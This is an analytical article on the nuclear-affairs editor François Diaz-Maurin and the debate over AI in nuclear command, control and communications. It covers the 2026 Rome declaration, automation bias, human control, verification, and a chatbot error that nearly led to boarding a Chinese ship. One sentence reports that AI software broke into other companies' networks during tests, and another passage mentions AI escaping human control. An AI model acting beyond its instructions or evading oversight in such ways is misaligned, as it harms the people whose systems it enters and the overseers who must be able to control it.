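# François Diaz-Maurin on AI and nuclear risk at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists

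## Diaz-Maurin's career and the nuclear decisions he writes about

François Diaz-Maurin is nuclear affairs editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a nonprofit publication on man-made threats to human survival. Scientists started it as a newsletter in 1945, after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It now covers nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies, and is best known for the Doomsday Clock, which a panel of experts sets each year.

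Diaz-Maurin's work deals with AI in one area, nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, networks and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and send orders to its forces. In July 2026, *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026) reported on a declaration by Nobel laureates about AI and nuclear weapons. In October he edited Slovic and Lin's *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026). He came to the subject as a nuclear engineer, and most of his published work has nothing to do with computers.

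### From reactor design to journalism

Diaz-Maurin studied civil engineering at the University of Rennes 1, earning a bachelor's degree in 2004 and a master's in 2007, according to his Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists biography, *François Diaz-Maurin*. He then spent four years as a research engineer in the nuclear industry, in Paris and Boston, working on the safety design of new reactors and on a plant to turn the tank waste at Hanford, a former US weapons site, into glass. The waste dates from the Second World War and the Cold War.

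He then moved into research, earning a doctorate in environmental and sustainability sciences from the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona in 2013. From 2017 to 2019 he did postdoctoral work at Stanford University on nuclear materials, nuclear security and the geochemistry of radioactive elements. He also held a visiting fellowship at the university's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) and has advised members of the European Parliament on nuclear issues.

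The Bulletin had hired Diaz-Maurin by October 2022, when he signed an article as associate editor for nuclear affairs. An old Stanford profile, FSI's *François Diaz-Maurin*, still lists him under that job title, and its latest entry dates from February 2023. The Bulletin's newsletter of September 26, 2024, which the British disarmament group Salisbury CND reposted as *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, September 26, 2024* (2024), lists him as "nuclear affairs editor." His title changed between October 2022 and September 2024, most likely after February 2023.

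In his early research, Diaz-Maurin asked why nuclear power has trouble competing with fossil fuels. A ton of uranium ore, a unit of heat and a unit of electricity are different things, and analysts who add them up differently get different answers. To address this, Diaz-Maurin and Giampietro (2013), in *A "Grammar" for assessing the performance of power-supply systems*, proposed a "grammar", a set of choices the analyst must declare before calculating anything. These choices are the categories (primary energy sources, energy carriers such as electricity, and production factors such as labor) and the parts of the supply system that count.

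With the grammar fixed, the analyst assesses a system's external constraints (the fuel it consumes and the waste and pollution it generates) and its internal constraints (the labor, power capacity and energy it needs to run). *Biophysical requirements of power-supply systems* (Díaz Maurin, 2012) had already split electricity production into modules so that each step of the nuclear process could be compared with its fossil counterpart. His earlier working paper, *The problem of the competitiveness of nuclear energy*, identified heat generation as the only phase in which the two systems differ.

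Diaz-Maurin and Giampietro found that nuclear power needs 570 to 640 hours of labor per gigawatt-hour of electricity, against 80 to 115 for fossil power. It also needs 5.9 to 9.5 kilowatts of capacity per gigawatt-hour, against 2.6 to 2.9. They summarize this as five to eight times the labor and "about twice" the capacity, though by their own ranges the capacity ratio could be anywhere from 2 to 3.7. Converting these figures into costs requires wages and interest rates, so they are suitably careful in writing only that the result "may explain" why investors stay away.

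### The 2022 article on nuclear war

As a journalist, he kept his habit of stating a scenario and then working through the quantities. The best example from before AI became one of his themes is his October 2022 article *Nowhere to hide: How a nuclear war would kill you — and almost everyone else*. It opens with a 90-second public service video in which New York City told residents to get inside, stay inside, and stay tuned during a nuclear attack. In the English text, excerpted in CISAC's *Nowhere to Hide*, Diaz-Maurin replies that "the house will be gone" for people within the blast radius.

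Diaz-Maurin (2022), in *无处藏身*, the Bulletin's Chinese edition of the article, starts from one 300-kiloton warhead of the kind that US Minuteman III missiles carry. Its fireball would be more than 600 meters across. People 13 kilometers away would suffer first-degree burns, and the blast would destroy most houses out to 4.7 kilometers. Over New York, such a warhead would kill more than a million people within 24 hours and seriously injure two million. He then scales up to two wars:

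| | India and Pakistan | United States and Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons used | 100 of 15 kilotons | 4,400 of 100 kilotons |
| Direct deaths | 27 million | at least 360 million |
| Soot in the stratosphere | 5 million metric tons | 150 million metric tons |
| Fall in average temperature | 1°C | 8°C |
| Loss of ozone | 25% | 75% |

The article's main point is that most of the deaths would come later, from famine. Soot would block sunlight and shorten growing seasons, harvests would fail, and countries would hoard food. Two years after a US-Russian war, 5.34 billion people could have starved, according to a study by Lili Xia and colleagues in *Nature Food*. That is nearly 15 times the number the explosions would kill. The physicians' group IPPNW used the same study in *Nuclear Famine 2022* (2022) to argue that a war with less than a twentieth of the world's nuclear weapons would still wreck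 the climate and food supplies.

Diaz-Maurin is open about the assumptions. The 4,400 warheads come from the limits in a 2002 treaty. A later treaty allows fewer, but he notes that actual warheads are larger than 100 kilotons, so about 3,000 of them would do similar damage. The soot estimate is less certain, and every climate figure depends on how much soot reaches the stratosphere. He writes that scientists doubted the early nuclear-winter studies because their inputs were uncertain, and he offers recent wildfires as a check on the newer models. Sunlight heated the smoke from fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20, and the smoke rose to between 10 and 20 kilometers, much as the models require.

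That supports the claim that smoke rises and stays up. It is much weaker evidence of how much soot burning cities would make, because the Australian fires sent up about 20,000 metric tons and the large-war scenario assumes 7,500 times as much. Many of the climate studies he cites also share an author, Alan Robock of Rutgers University, whom he thanks at the end. The article is a clear and well-sourced account of one school of research, and its famine total is best read as that school's estimate.

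Diaz-Maurin writes little in the article about how such a war would begin. He mentions Russian threats over Ukraine and warns of escalation from a "limited" nuclear strike to a general exchange. The argument about AI is mostly about how a war would begin, and following it requires knowing how a launch decision works.

### From a missile warning to a launch order

Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, quotes US doctrine's definition of nuclear command and control (NC2) as the exercise of authority over nuclear operations "by the President as the chief executive and head of state." NC3 is the equipment used to exercise that authority. Shanahan, a lieutenant general, lists five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces. Staff do the first two long before any crisis.

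Suppose Russia fires missiles at the United States. In the first step, early warning, satellites and radars detect the missiles and command centers combine the reports. Officers and intelligence analysts then judge whether the attack is real and how large it is. The president discusses with advisers the options that planners prepared in advance, and decides. Communications links carry the order to the crews, who launch.

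All of these steps must fit within the missiles' flight time if the aim is to fire before the warheads land. Starr, Eden and Postol (2015), in *What would happen if an 800-kiloton nuclear warhead detonated above midtown Manhattan?*, put that at under 30 minutes for Russian intercontinental missiles. A missile from a submarine close to the coast would leave less time. The president must decide after the attack is detected and assessed, but early enough for the order to reach the crews. The time available depends on where the missiles start, how soon the sensors' readings agree and how fast aides can reach the president. Shanahan writes of "mere minutes" for a launch on warning. In a slower crisis, leaders may have days or weeks.

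AI could be used at any of these steps. In February 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank founded by Manhattan Project veterans, gathered 30 specialists to discuss where it would be most dangerous. The table follows their findings in the federation's *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025).

| Step | What AI could do | The specialists' view |
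|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Merge data from several command centers | Low stakes; older, rule-based AI already does this |
| Intelligence analysis | Combine satellite, sensor and human reports | More worrying with generative AI |
| Decision support | Draft plans and options, predict what an adversary will do | Higher risk |
| Communications | Verify identities and signals, keep forces working when links fail | More worrying with generative AI |
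| Launch | Authorize or carry out a strike | The report recommends a ban |

There is some reason to doubt the low rating for early warning. The same specialists said that AI worried them least where people could check its output without time pressure, and a missile warning leaves almost no time for checking. Their rating makes sense for simple software that combines data streams, but not for a system that judges whether an attack is under way.

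The two sources also seem to disagree on how far nuclear states have gone in adopting AI. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems, while the Federation's specialists said a few months earlier that AI was already there, in early warning and signals processing. They probably define AI differently, since the Federation counts old rule-based programs. Shanahan worries more that ordinary military and intelligence systems feed information to the nuclear ones, so a president could end up relying on AI-made analysis without knowing it.

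Under *sole authority*, the US president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Advisers may object, but the order does not need their consent, so anything that misleads the president at the moment of decision can be enough to lead to a nuclear order. The arrangement is also controversial for reasons unrelated to AI. During the Iran war, Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, warned about a president whose psychological traits may trigger unwise nuclear use. Diaz-Maurin edited that article too.

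*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. If a program rates an incoming attack as almost certain while one radar shows nothing, an officer who would look into the radar given an hour may well go with the program given two minutes. The Federation's specialists pointed to considerable research in which people follow a machine's directions even when they can see good reasons not to, and Shanahan expects time pressure and stress to make this worse.

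*Human control* is the requirement that people make any decision to use nuclear weapons and are really able to judge it. If the president gives the order only because a program reported an attack and nobody had time to question it, a person has formally decided but has judged very little. Four of the five major nuclear powers have made political statements that humans should control these decisions. The Federation's specialists found no agreement on what that means in practice, and they knew of no US guidance for assessing proposals to add AI.

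Supporters of AI in these systems reasonably argue that faster analysis could leave the president more minutes to think. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", under human authority. Some of the Federation's specialists liked the idea of a longer decision window, but others expected quick analysis to push leaders to decide quickly, speeding up the whole conflict. Nobody had yet compared AI with other ways of gaining time, such as a change of doctrine.

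### Writing an article and editing one

As an editor, Diaz-Maurin finds and handles other people's work, including much of the Bulletin's material on these questions. Before the 2024 US election, for example, the Bulletin asked nuclear experts what journalists should ask the candidates. Diaz-Maurin and John Mecklin, then editor-in-chief, signed the collection, and contributors signed their own entries. Diaz-Maurin's biography page also invites pitches on nuclear affairs. Under *The Bulletin's publishing contract and terms* (2023), the magazine and the writer agree in writing on the subject, length and due date of each piece.

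The Bulletin's staff editors also write articles. In 2024, general AI coverage was the responsibility of Sara Goudarzi, the disruptive technologies editor, who wrote an article on AI hype. This helps explain why Diaz-Maurin has written little about AI.

The Bulletin's website lists an article's authors in the byline under the headline and its editor in the page's underlying data. For example, the byline of *Climate change exacerbates nuclear risks in the Arctic* lists only Gryazin and Marinova (2026), and the data list Diaz-Maurin as editor. But the same data also put his name after the words "Written by" in the social media preview, so anyone who takes a citation from there will credit him with an article he did not write. The article by Slovic and Lin has the same flaw.

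An editor credit in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists shows little about how much Diaz-Maurin shaped a text. He has one on *Etienne Marcuz*, which is only a contributor's biography. The credit shows that he handled the page, but it isn't evidence that he agrees with its argument. He is both the editor of the Rome article and, with Mecklin, a named author, so that article is a better source for his own account of AI and nuclear weapons.

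## The 2026 Rome report and the call to keep AI out of nuclear decisions

Diaz-Maurin and John Mecklin filed *AI for peace* from Rome on July 17, 2026, a day after the Nobel laureates signed their declaration there. The Bulletin labeled it "Analysis", and the reporters mix their own judgments with what they heard.

Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin write that the speed of AI may leave people little room to think and decide in a future nuclear crisis. They also warn that stronger cyberattacks and near-instant disinformation make such a crisis more likely. These dangers can build on each other. Suppose a forged video shows one country's missile crews preparing to fire while a cyberattack disables the other country's radar. Leaders might need a day to expose the forgery but have only minutes to decide how to respond.

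The laureates are less cautious. In the passage that the reporters quote at length, they state as fact that AI in nuclear systems "leaves little time for, or even replaces, human judgement in a crisis". Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin call the description harrowing. They also omit, with an ellipsis, a sentence about a slower route to war than the others, in which the laureates predict that AI will probably cause mass job loss and sharpen economic competition between nuclear-armed states.

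The reporters write that so large and diverse a group had never before addressed AI and nuclear weapons together, and that it "could have real impact." They cite the Vatican's power to bring people together and a remark by Brian Schmidt, who won the 2011 physics prize. Schmidt told them that he might reach a million people, but the pope can reach 2 billion. A large audience still gives the laureates little direct control over nuclear command systems, because nine governments run those systems and the laureates need them to act.

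The Bulletin was also involved in the event. Mecklin moderated the July 14 session on AI in nuclear weapon systems, according to a photo caption in Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). Clarke reports in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026) that Daniel Holz, who chairs the Bulletin's Science and Security Board, spoke at the closing press conference. The Bulletin also hosts the declaration's text. The article is a good guide to who met and what they asked for, but it is not an independent view of how much the meeting mattered.

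AI seems to have had little place in Diaz-Maurin's account of 2025. His December review compared the nuclear year to the film *Back to the Future*, with an old atomic age returning. A newsletter from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) introduced the review without mentioning AI, and also listed a separate article by Héloïse Fayet on nuclear risk in an AI world.

### The Rome Declaration

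The assembly met from July 14 to 16 at Borgo Laudato Si', part of the papal estate at Castel Gandolfo. Pugwash, the scientists' disarmament movement, helped organize it and published its own account, *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026). Clarke reports that more than 200 people came, including nuclear researchers, religious leaders and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Participants discussed the draft between public panels, according to ANU's *Professor Toni Erskine speaks at Global Nobel Laureates Assembly* (2026).

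Over a dozen laureates signed the result at the Capitol in Rome. The signatories at the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly included two Peace Prize winners, the former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos and the Congolese surgeon Denis Mukwege. The text, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), has six principles:

| Principle | Main demands |
|---|---|
| Disarming the next arms race | Share the benefits of AI and hold back its most destabilizing uses |
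| Responsible development | AI developers publish the principles that guide their models and accept liability for them |
| Responsible use | No automated system makes the final launch decision; a treaty bans "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems |
| Responsible governance | Governments and companies build shared mechanisms for a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI |
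| Responsible leadership | Young people get education, mentors and a part in decisions |
| Nuclear disarmament | States negotiate the elimination of nuclear weapons within an agreed time, and meanwhile lower alert levels and extend decision time |

The laureates' only absolute rule on nuclear command concerns the final launch decision. They do not ask states to remove AI from early warning, intelligence or communications, so how much they would forbid there depends on what "reckless" means. They also want nuclear states to carry out fail-safe reviews, which look for ways someone could use AI to seize or manipulate nuclear forces.

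The demands on AI developers go well beyond nuclear weapons. The laureates say that no organization should start fully automated "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems without people, unless it can monitor and halt the process, and that governments should not permit it either. More than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders had already made a related request on July 29, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Clarke calls that request vague, and the Rome demand for a slowdown is hardly more precise, since it does not specify who would slow down, by how much or when.

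### What Rome added to the Chicago declaration

A year earlier, about 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts had met in Chicago, and the Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025) issued a declaration there on preventing nuclear war. The Bulletin helped organize the meeting, and 129 laureates signed the declaration, according to the Bulletin's president in Bell (2025), *A Thanksgiving message from the Bulletin of Atomic Scientists*.

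AI takes up one paragraph of the Chicago text, among requests about nuclear testing, arms treaties, missile defense and weapons in space. The signatories ask for talks between states on AI, "meaningful and enhanced" human control over nuclear command, and more time to check whether information is reliable. They also ask for a two-person rule, requiring at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear force.

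The Rome text added the treaty, the fail-safe reviews and all the demands on AI companies. It kept the request for more decision time but dropped the two-person rule, which is a real loss. The Chicago signatories justified the rule by human fallibility, but it would also give some protection against bad machine advice, because a second person would have to accept the advice. Two people reading the same AI-made summary could still make the same mistake. In the United States, the rule would also mean ending the president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch.

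The Rome signatories also take a harder line on deterrence than they did in Chicago, where they conceded that fear of nuclear war helped keep some stability among nations. The Rome text rejects the belief that lasting security can rest on fear. Nikita Gryazin, in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), finds the Chicago proposals on human control and decision time more specific. That seems right. The Rome text is broader and more ambitious, but a defense ministry would find the Chicago proposals easier to act on.

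### What Biden and Xi agreed

The best-known promise by governments came on November 16, 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never said this before, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

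It committed them to very little. Each government put the sentence in its own account of the meeting, but they did not define its terms, agree on a way to check compliance, or promise anything about early warning, planning or targeting. Herbert Lin is a Stanford researcher who sits on the Bulletin's Science and Security Board and later co-wrote the October 2026 article that Diaz-Maurin edited. His *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) describes an imagined chain of command with no people between the satellite data and the confident recommendation that reaches the leader. Such a system would keep the promise, though the leader would have only the information the AI supplied.

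Gryazin suggests that the promise would, at a minimum, require leaders to know when AI produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions, and have the authority and time to ignore it.

Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) credits the statement with easing worries that the major powers might automate launch decisions. But according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, neither government's account of Donald Trump's May 2026 meeting with Xi in Beijing explicitly mentioned technology issues.

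By July 2026, all five major nuclear powers, along with India and Pakistan, had made similar promises, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The US military defines a human as "in the loop" when a weapon needs a person to select and authorize its targets. A person "on the loop" can only step in to stop it. The nuclear powers have no shared definition, and the association knew of no active talks on one. The Rome signatories want a treaty to protect "meaningful human control", but Russia objects to that phrase in international agreements because it has no clear meaning in international law.

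### The case for a treaty

Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, made the strongest argument for binding limits at the assembly. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) begins with the point that a promise about the launch order does not cover the information and options that reach the leader. A president under time pressure could receive a list of strike options composed by an algorithm, without anyone having considered what it left out. Each military also wants to process information faster than its rivals, so none has much reason to hold back alone.

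He also distrusts national policies because governments can change them, and recent US policy gives him reason to. The first draft of a US-led declaration on military AI in 2023 included human control over nuclear decisions, but the published version does not. The United States voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the US delegation's fear of "a global governance regime" for the technology. In March 2026 the head of US nuclear forces told Congress that AI was now "integral" to his command's mission. If militaries rely on AI more each year, clear prohibitions will be easier to agree on now than after militaries have built their plans around it.

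Skeptics see no need for such rules. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, militaries are spending billions on AI, but not for nuclear decision-making, and authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to give up power. In China, one man has the authority to launch. This is a good answer to the fear that a state will let a computer launch nuclear weapons, and Lin agrees that nobody has seriously proposed doing so. It doesn't address Kimball's concern about what leaders see and hear before they decide.

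### What would count as reckless?

The Rome text does not define meaningful human control, and Pugwash reports that defining it was a recurrent difficulty at the assembly. Kimball proposes that states keep AI that helps with early warning physically disconnected from launch authority and not use AI to choose nuclear targets. They would also build automatic "firebreaks" into command systems to block any step towards nuclear use that no human had approved.

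These rules are clear, but an incident that Lin describes shows a gap in them. In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into a working US warning computer, and the screens showed a Soviet attack. Lin thinks an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have called the attack real, because a realistic tape contains the same data a real attack would produce. Someone had to look beyond that data to recognize the false alarm. An AI disconnected from the missiles couldn't launch them, but it could still convince the president to do so.

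A second approach, in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, is to set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch. This would cover every part of the system, including the people, but the probability is hard to measure. No accidental nuclear launch has ever started a war, so analysts would have to estimate the figure from models, and each government would use its own.

Lin's paper has the most useful test, a list of six conditions that make a use of AI less risky. The table applies them to one use he recommends and to the 1979 problem.

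| Lin's condition | Predicting which missile parts will fail | Judging whether an attack is under way |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cost little | Yes | No |
| Companies do something similar | Yes | Not closely |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | A few minutes |
| There is a clear right answer to check against | Yes | Only after the warheads land, or don't |
| The rest of the system works without the AI | Yes | Only if staff keep the older tools |
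| Something independent can limit the damage | Yes, inspections | Very little after a launch |

Lin says a use of AI makes more sense the more conditions it meets. He gives no cut-off and warns against adding the conditions up on a single scale, so they would help a defense ministry more than a treaty lawyer. But they show why a complete ban would be a mistake. AI could even strengthen human control, for instance by flagging staff who have become unfit to handle nuclear weapons so that a person can review their cases.

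### Can anyone check?

Lin doubts that a treaty could work. In earlier arms control, countries could use satellites to monitor each other's missile tests and construction of submarines and missile silos, but satellite images don't show software. On-site inspectors would have to read the code actually running on a computer, and a determined government could disguise the code's purpose. He concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

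He therefore puts his hopes in self-restraint. This makes sense for some of the risks, because a government has strong reasons not to let a faulty program lead it into a nuclear war. Self-restraint is weaker where AI gives a military advantage, such as finding an enemy's submarines, and Lin expects no acceptable agreement there either. Relying on self-restraint also leaves each country dependent on how careful other governments are, since a false alarm in Moscow could lead Russia to destroy New York.

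UN votes suggest that a treaty is a long way off. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demanded human control over nuclear command systems and urged nuclear states to publish policies requiring it. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to RSIS (2026). Although it fell far short of a treaty, no nuclear-armed state supported it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. US and Russian opposition also led to a weak agreement at talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026. The agreement left open whether any future rules would be binding, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported.

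The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command*, published in November 2026, is more optimistic about agreements than Lin is. It argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. Gryazin's proposals show how that might start without a treaty. He models them on the Vienna Document, under which European states exchange military information and announce major exercises in advance. Nuclear states could voluntarily tell each other their rules for human control, give notice of exercises with autonomous systems, and set up a channel for incidents involving AI. Each could also carry out the Rome fail-safe reviews at home and repeat them as the technology changes, testing whether someone could corrupt the data and whether people can still override the machines.

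None of this would prove what software a rival runs. Some of the Rome disarmament demands are easier to check and would also make AI errors less dangerous. Satellites can see missile silos, and Lin points out that a country without missiles in silos would not need to launch them on warning, before it knew whether an attack was real. He takes no position on scrapping such missiles.

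## The argument that today's AI could mislead leaders into nuclear war

The clearest example of Diaz-Maurin's editing on AI is an article by the psychologist Paul Slovic and Herbert Lin, which the Bulletin published on October 2, 2026. He also made its illustration, which shows a large blue robotic hand pointing at a person behind a desk in an ornate office. Like Kimball, Slovic and Lin worry about what leaders see before they decide, but they pay more attention to how leaders think.

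Slovic and Lin open with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI developers believe their work could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Superintelligence does not exist yet, they respond, and existing systems could cause a nuclear war while people nominally remain in charge. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Leaders judge nuclear war badly. They can't feel the difference between large death tolls, and they fix on immediate goals such as saving troops.
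2. AI can shape what information reaches them, how much of it and how fast.
3. False or ambiguous information makes their judgment worse. So does too much information, or accurate information without its context.
4. A leader could order a nuclear strike even though no machine had launched a weapon, recommended a strike or intended harm.

They want institutional safeguards that protect leaders from their own worst impulses when AI adds to the pressure to act. The need is greatest where one person alone can order a nuclear strike, as in the United States.

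### Psychic numbing

*Psychic numbing* is the failure of people's concern to grow in step with the number of people suffering. People rely on emotion to recognize danger, and a million deaths can feel like only a number. Sometimes concern falls as the number rises. Attention is also limited. A president can easily picture soldiers coming home, but the failed harvests and famine that cause most of the deaths in Diaz-Maurin's 2022 article seem vague and far away.

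The main evidence in the article is a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults, which Slovic and Lin describe as one of their own. Participants read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win. In this scenario, a nuclear strike on a major city would end the war sooner, with no more American troop deaths. Each person first chose after seeing one version of the strike, and later chose again with both versions side by side.

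| What participants saw | Support for a nuclear strike |
|---|---|
| Only a strike killing 100,000 civilians | 31.6% |
| Only a strike killing 2 million civilians | 27.6% |
| Both: chose the strike killing 2 million | 5.1% |
| Both: chose either strike | 40% |

Support for the nuclear option was only about one-eighth lower when the strike would kill 2 million people instead of 100,000. When people compared the two strikes, they saw the difference, and support for the larger one collapsed. But total support for using a nuclear weapon rose. If everyone had kept to their earlier standard, about 32 percent would have accepted the smaller strike. Slovic and Lin attribute the extra 8 points to a contrast effect, in which killing 100,000 people looks moderate beside killing 2 million. Asking the same people a second time may also have changed some answers.

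No AI took part in the experiment, and the participants were members of the public with no advisers and nothing at stake. The experiment supports the first step of the argument but doesn't test the others. The participants had explicit casualty estimates, so better information would not have prevented the numbing. The options offered also affected their choices, so decision-support software could sway a decision without giving any false numbers, by adding a more terrible option to the list. Slovic and Lin have a similar worry about a Pentagon review that aims to give the president more nuclear options in a crisis.

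The result also suggests that AI could be put to good use showing the death tolls of different options side by side, including the option of not using nuclear weapons.

### How a crisis could grow

Slovic and Lin's own example of how a crisis could grow begins with a hypothetical military exercise. An AI system correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official suspects the movement may be preparation for something.

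The official files a report of "possible launch preparations". A program that summarizes the hour's reports for senior staff drops the word "possible". Commanders move their own launchers out of their bases as a precaution. The other country's software correctly detects that movement, and an official there draws the same conclusion. Each side now has accurate evidence that the other is moving missiles, and takes it as proof of what it already suspected.

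By the second hour, the president's staff have hundreds of items to read, including some forged videos. Five of the items repeat the first report in different words, so one official's guess appears to have five sources. The staff then offer the president two ways to destroy the launchers, one that would kill 2 million people and one that would kill 100,000. The smaller strike looks restrained, and it would protect troops near the border, who are much easier to picture than the people who would starve two years later.

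The only AI error in the official reports is one missing word. A telephone call could end the crisis at almost any point if someone had time to make it. People could also do all of this without AI, since officials have always dropped caveats and misread exercises. AI makes alerts, summaries and forgeries faster and cheaper to produce, but how much that adds to the danger is unknown.

The Bulletin has published other work on this problem. It summarized Héloïse Fayet's *Algorithms of misperception* (2025) as a warning that the coming decade's challenge includes managing how people perceive and distort nuclear realities. In 2023 it published *Artificial escalation*, a scenario by Anthony Aguirre, Emilia Javorsky and Max Tegmark. Slovic and Lin link to that scenario when they describe the fear that AI could escape human control, which they set aside.

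### The false report about a Chinese ship

Slovic and Lin link to a real case that can be compared with the theory. The CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program.

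According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at US Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look like normal intelligence work. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

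CNN's account comes from four unnamed people. The Pentagon did not respond to its questions, and CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying. One of the four said the episode "almost started a war", but several more decisions would have had to go wrong for boarding a ship to lead to a nuclear strike.

Even so, this is good evidence for the middle of Slovic and Lin's argument. An ordinary chatbot under human supervision made a common kind of mistake that nearly led to armed action against a nuclear power. It happened outside the nuclear command system, in the kind of routine intelligence work that Shanahan worries about. A person caught the mistake by going back to the sources. Officials had enough time for that because the case involved a ship at sea, but they might not have enough if a missile were in flight.

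In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) uses the incident to argue that the technology industry is too busy with imaginary disasters to notice a real one. He is right that the incident deserved more attention. But he also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic software unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during tests, so the danger of AI acting outside its instructions is not imaginary. Slovic and Lin's claim is narrower and easier to defend because it does not depend on dismissing that danger.

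### Would a leader hand over the decision?

Peter W. Singer, a defense analyst, thinks researchers and officials worry too much about machines launching nuclear weapons. In a June 2026 article in AI Frontiers, he makes a strong case that no government is likely to allow it. An AI system with that power would have to keep working properly when an enemy feeds it false data, and engineers have found this very hard to achieve. They also have no data from nuclear wars to train it on. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) raises the related problem that peacetime data differ from data in a crisis.

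Singer adds that militaries have little use for such a system. They want AI for fast, repeated work, such as finding a hidden launcher, hitting it and checking whether it was destroyed, but nuclear forces mostly aim at large targets that planners picked long ago. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved nuclear decisions.

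Singer still agrees with Slovic and Lin that AI is making humans more likely to start a nuclear war. He warns that AI-made images have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and that military AI will make errors because no two wars are alike. He also says that leaders under time pressure tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, some of the most dangerous proposals came in the first days, but there was time to reject them.

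He gives two further reasons for concern, both about relations between states. The first is arms racing. China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads to the American 3,700, but Singer doubts that any government would accept being that far behind in AI, because a rival's lead might become permanent. Governments also can't count AI capabilities the way they count ships, which makes those capabilities easier to exaggerate.

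The second is the spread of hypersonic boost-glide weapons, which use AI-enabled guidance to maneuver around sensors. Singer estimates that they could cut a decision window of 15 to 30 minutes to less than 10. That estimate may be too pessimistic for the United States, whose satellites would still detect the rocket that launches the glider, though they might not show where it was heading. Singer would put arms control effort into these weapons because they already exist and shorten the time to think, and he regards many measures to keep AI out of nuclear launch as symbolic.

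Singer disagrees with Slovic and Lin about how far AI could sway a leader. He writes that leaders would not blindly follow a machine against their own judgment, and notes that only 3 percent of Americans think people should trust information from AI almost all the time. But Slovic and Lin describe a leader whose judgment already rests on AI output. Distrust of AI doesn't protect a leader when a report that relies on AI looks like any other, as it did in the case of the Chinese ship. Automation bias could weaken that distrust even when the report is clearly labeled as AI output.

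Another objection to Singer is that a leader might have a reason to give up control. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, imagine that Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on any NATO country that intervenes. NATO could reasonably doubt the threat, because carrying it out would bring nuclear retaliation on Russia. If a computer would carry out the threat automatically, Russia's leaders could no longer back down, and NATO would have more reason to believe the threat.

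Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with British members of parliament and the general public. Respondents found the automated threat more credible and were more willing to give in to it. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, known as Dead Hand, is a partial precedent. It monitored for a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the leadership, passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official. It kept a person in the decision and was meant for retaliation.

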